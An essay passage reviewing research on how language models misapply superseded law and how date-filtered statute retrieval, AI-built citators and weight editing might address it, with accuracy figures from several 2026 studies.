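For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Civil Code and half under the earlier statutes. They gave nine models the facts and the claim, and asked which provisions applied. Running every model on every case would have cost too much, so they drew 100 cases from each half and repeated this four times.

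All nine models scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied. The scoring was equally strict for both halves, requiring both the right provision and the right version.

The models had learned the old law, since they were right 88% to 100% of the time when shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. A short reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to about 11%.

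These results are a strong argument against unlearning superseded law. The models had the knowledge they needed but applied it badly. A better prompt partly fixed this, though no prompt would have helped if engineers had removed the repealed statutes.

### What retrieval adds

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested both kinds of mistake on German statutes. One question concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025, but a model whose training data end in 2024 will probably say it is invalid. Other questions describe events from before a change in the law, so the old version applies.

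Legal experts accepted 312 of the 697 questions an AI model had drafted. Prior and colleagues then compared models answering from memory, models with web search, and models that received statutes from a database. A program extracted the date from each question and passed on only the statute versions in force on that date. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion, for questions that turn on a single provision. The last column shows results for a setup in which the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.

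| Model and type of question | Memory only | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law governs | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, older law governs | 37% | 40% | 44% |

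Yes-or-no questions inflate the scores in the first column, because a guess is right half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but its reasoning was never fully correct. The prompt also lowers the scores, because it told models to rely on the legal texts provided but included none, and some refused to answer.

Web search was an unreliable substitute for the database. On questions about older law, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower (out of 1) when the events were long past than when they were recent. Search engines tend to return the current version of a statute, which is the wrong one for a case from 2009. The accuracy of Prior and colleagues' own system also fell substantially when they removed its date filter.

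### Citators

For case law, the equivalent of a dated statute is a citator, a database that records how later cases treat earlier ones. Lawyers have long used commercial citators such as Shepard's and KeyCite, whose editors read new decisions and put warning flags on old ones. When a lawyer asks about proof of intent in fraud, a retrieval system can find the relevant opinions and look up each one in the citator before passing it to the model. In case B, the model would receive the trial ruling with the note "reversed, 2026", together with the appeals court's opinion. An editor can add the note on the day of the reversal without changing the model's weights.

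This depends on the citator being right. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, cite two earlier comparisons in which commercial citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. They tested whether language models could classify citations as the editors do, using 239 citations that a legal expert had classified. Gemini 2.5 Flash put 79.1% in the correct one of five broad groups, and GPT-5-mini chose an acceptable label from 16 finer ones for 67.7%.

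These scores are less impressive than they look. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 citations. Gemini found 21 of the 30 citations that recorded an overruling, a reversal or something similar, which are the most important group for a lawyer. The researchers had also picked out the relevant paragraphs in advance, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

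Free Law Project is building a free citator with AI. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes a test on about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, 149 of them overruled. A program found each place where a later opinion cited the earlier one, and sent a language model the six sentences before and after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overruled opinions, with a combined accuracy score (F1) above 80%. Mistral Large was the only model that was right more than 80% of the time when it flagged an opinion as overruled.

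If Claude found exactly 90% of the overruled opinions and its combined score was exactly 80%, it caught 134 of the 149 and wrongly flagged about 52 good opinions, so about 72% of its flags were right. Real case law is a harder test because overruled opinions are much rarer in it. If later courts had overruled one opinion in 100, the same error rates over 10,000 opinions would produce 90 correct flags and about 600 false ones, so a person would have to check every flag. The models Gao tested are now old, and newer ones should do better, but the rarity of overruled cases will remain a problem.

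According to Gao, the project had not yet covered which courts can overrule which others, or the path of a single case through its appeals. Case B needs the second. Tracking appeals should be easier to automate than tracking overrulings, because an appeals court normally identifies the judgment it is reviewing and states the result. However, the two decisions may be on different websites under different docket numbers, and someone has to link them.

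### Where retrieval still fails

A correct flag can still mislead if it applies to the whole case. The appeals court in case B reversed because the evidence of intent was too weak. If the trial judge also ruled sensibly on whether bank records were admissible, a lawyer might still cite that ruling and note the reversal. A system that drops every flagged case would hide the ruling, so it is better to show the model both the flag and the reason for the reversal.

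Huang and colleagues point out that filtering by date can't settle which law applies, because Chinese rules sometimes extend a newer provision to older events, for example to fill a gap in the earlier law. Somebody also has to decide which event matters before the filter can work. The German questions stated the date clearly enough for a simple program to find it, but real clients often don't.

The model also has to use the sources it receives. Given the right versions of the statutes, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion on 81% of the questions about older law, but its reasoning was fully correct on only 49%. A lawyer who checks only the conclusion would miss many of those errors. A model may also cite a case from its training data without looking it up. Developers can prevent most of this by having a separate program check every citation in the draft against the citator before the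 user sees it.

### Editing the weights instead

Fact editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, while its other answers ideally stay the same. It suits cases where a new fact replaces an old one, such as the name of a company's chief executive. A reversal is more complicated because the jury's 2022 verdict remains a historical fact, and the model has to learn that it no longer has legal effect.

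A reversal also has consequences that one edited sentence may not cover. The reversal in case B changes the answers to questions about whether the bookkeeper has a fraud conviction, whether the state must refund a fine, and whether later decisions that relied on the trial ruling are still safe. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that the training text would also have to state the reversal in several different ways. Ten rewordings for each of the 21,587 Massachusetts cases would come to about 216,000 new passages. If they used people's names, each passage would again put a name next to a drug charge.

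Prior and colleagues describe research showing that further training on recent law can also overwrite what a model learned about older law, which lawyers still need for older cases. One system they describe, LexTempus, avoids this by freezing the main model, adding small modules as the law changes, and using a program to pick the right module for each question. But it can adapt only after the new law appears in its training data.

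Changing the weights makes more sense for a major overruling, because the next training run will include thousands of documents that discuss it anyway. It may also be the only option for a model that people download and run without a database. For ordinary reversals, developers could more cheaply add each opinion's date and later history to the training file before the next run, so that the 2022 ruling always appears with the words "reversed in 2026".

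Developers should not train a reversal into a model under a private person's name. If a court expunges a bookkeeper's case after the judgment is reversed, an editor can delete a database entry about it in a minute. A developer that had trained the reversal into its model under the bookkeeper's name would have to remove the name, the charge and the reversal from the weights.
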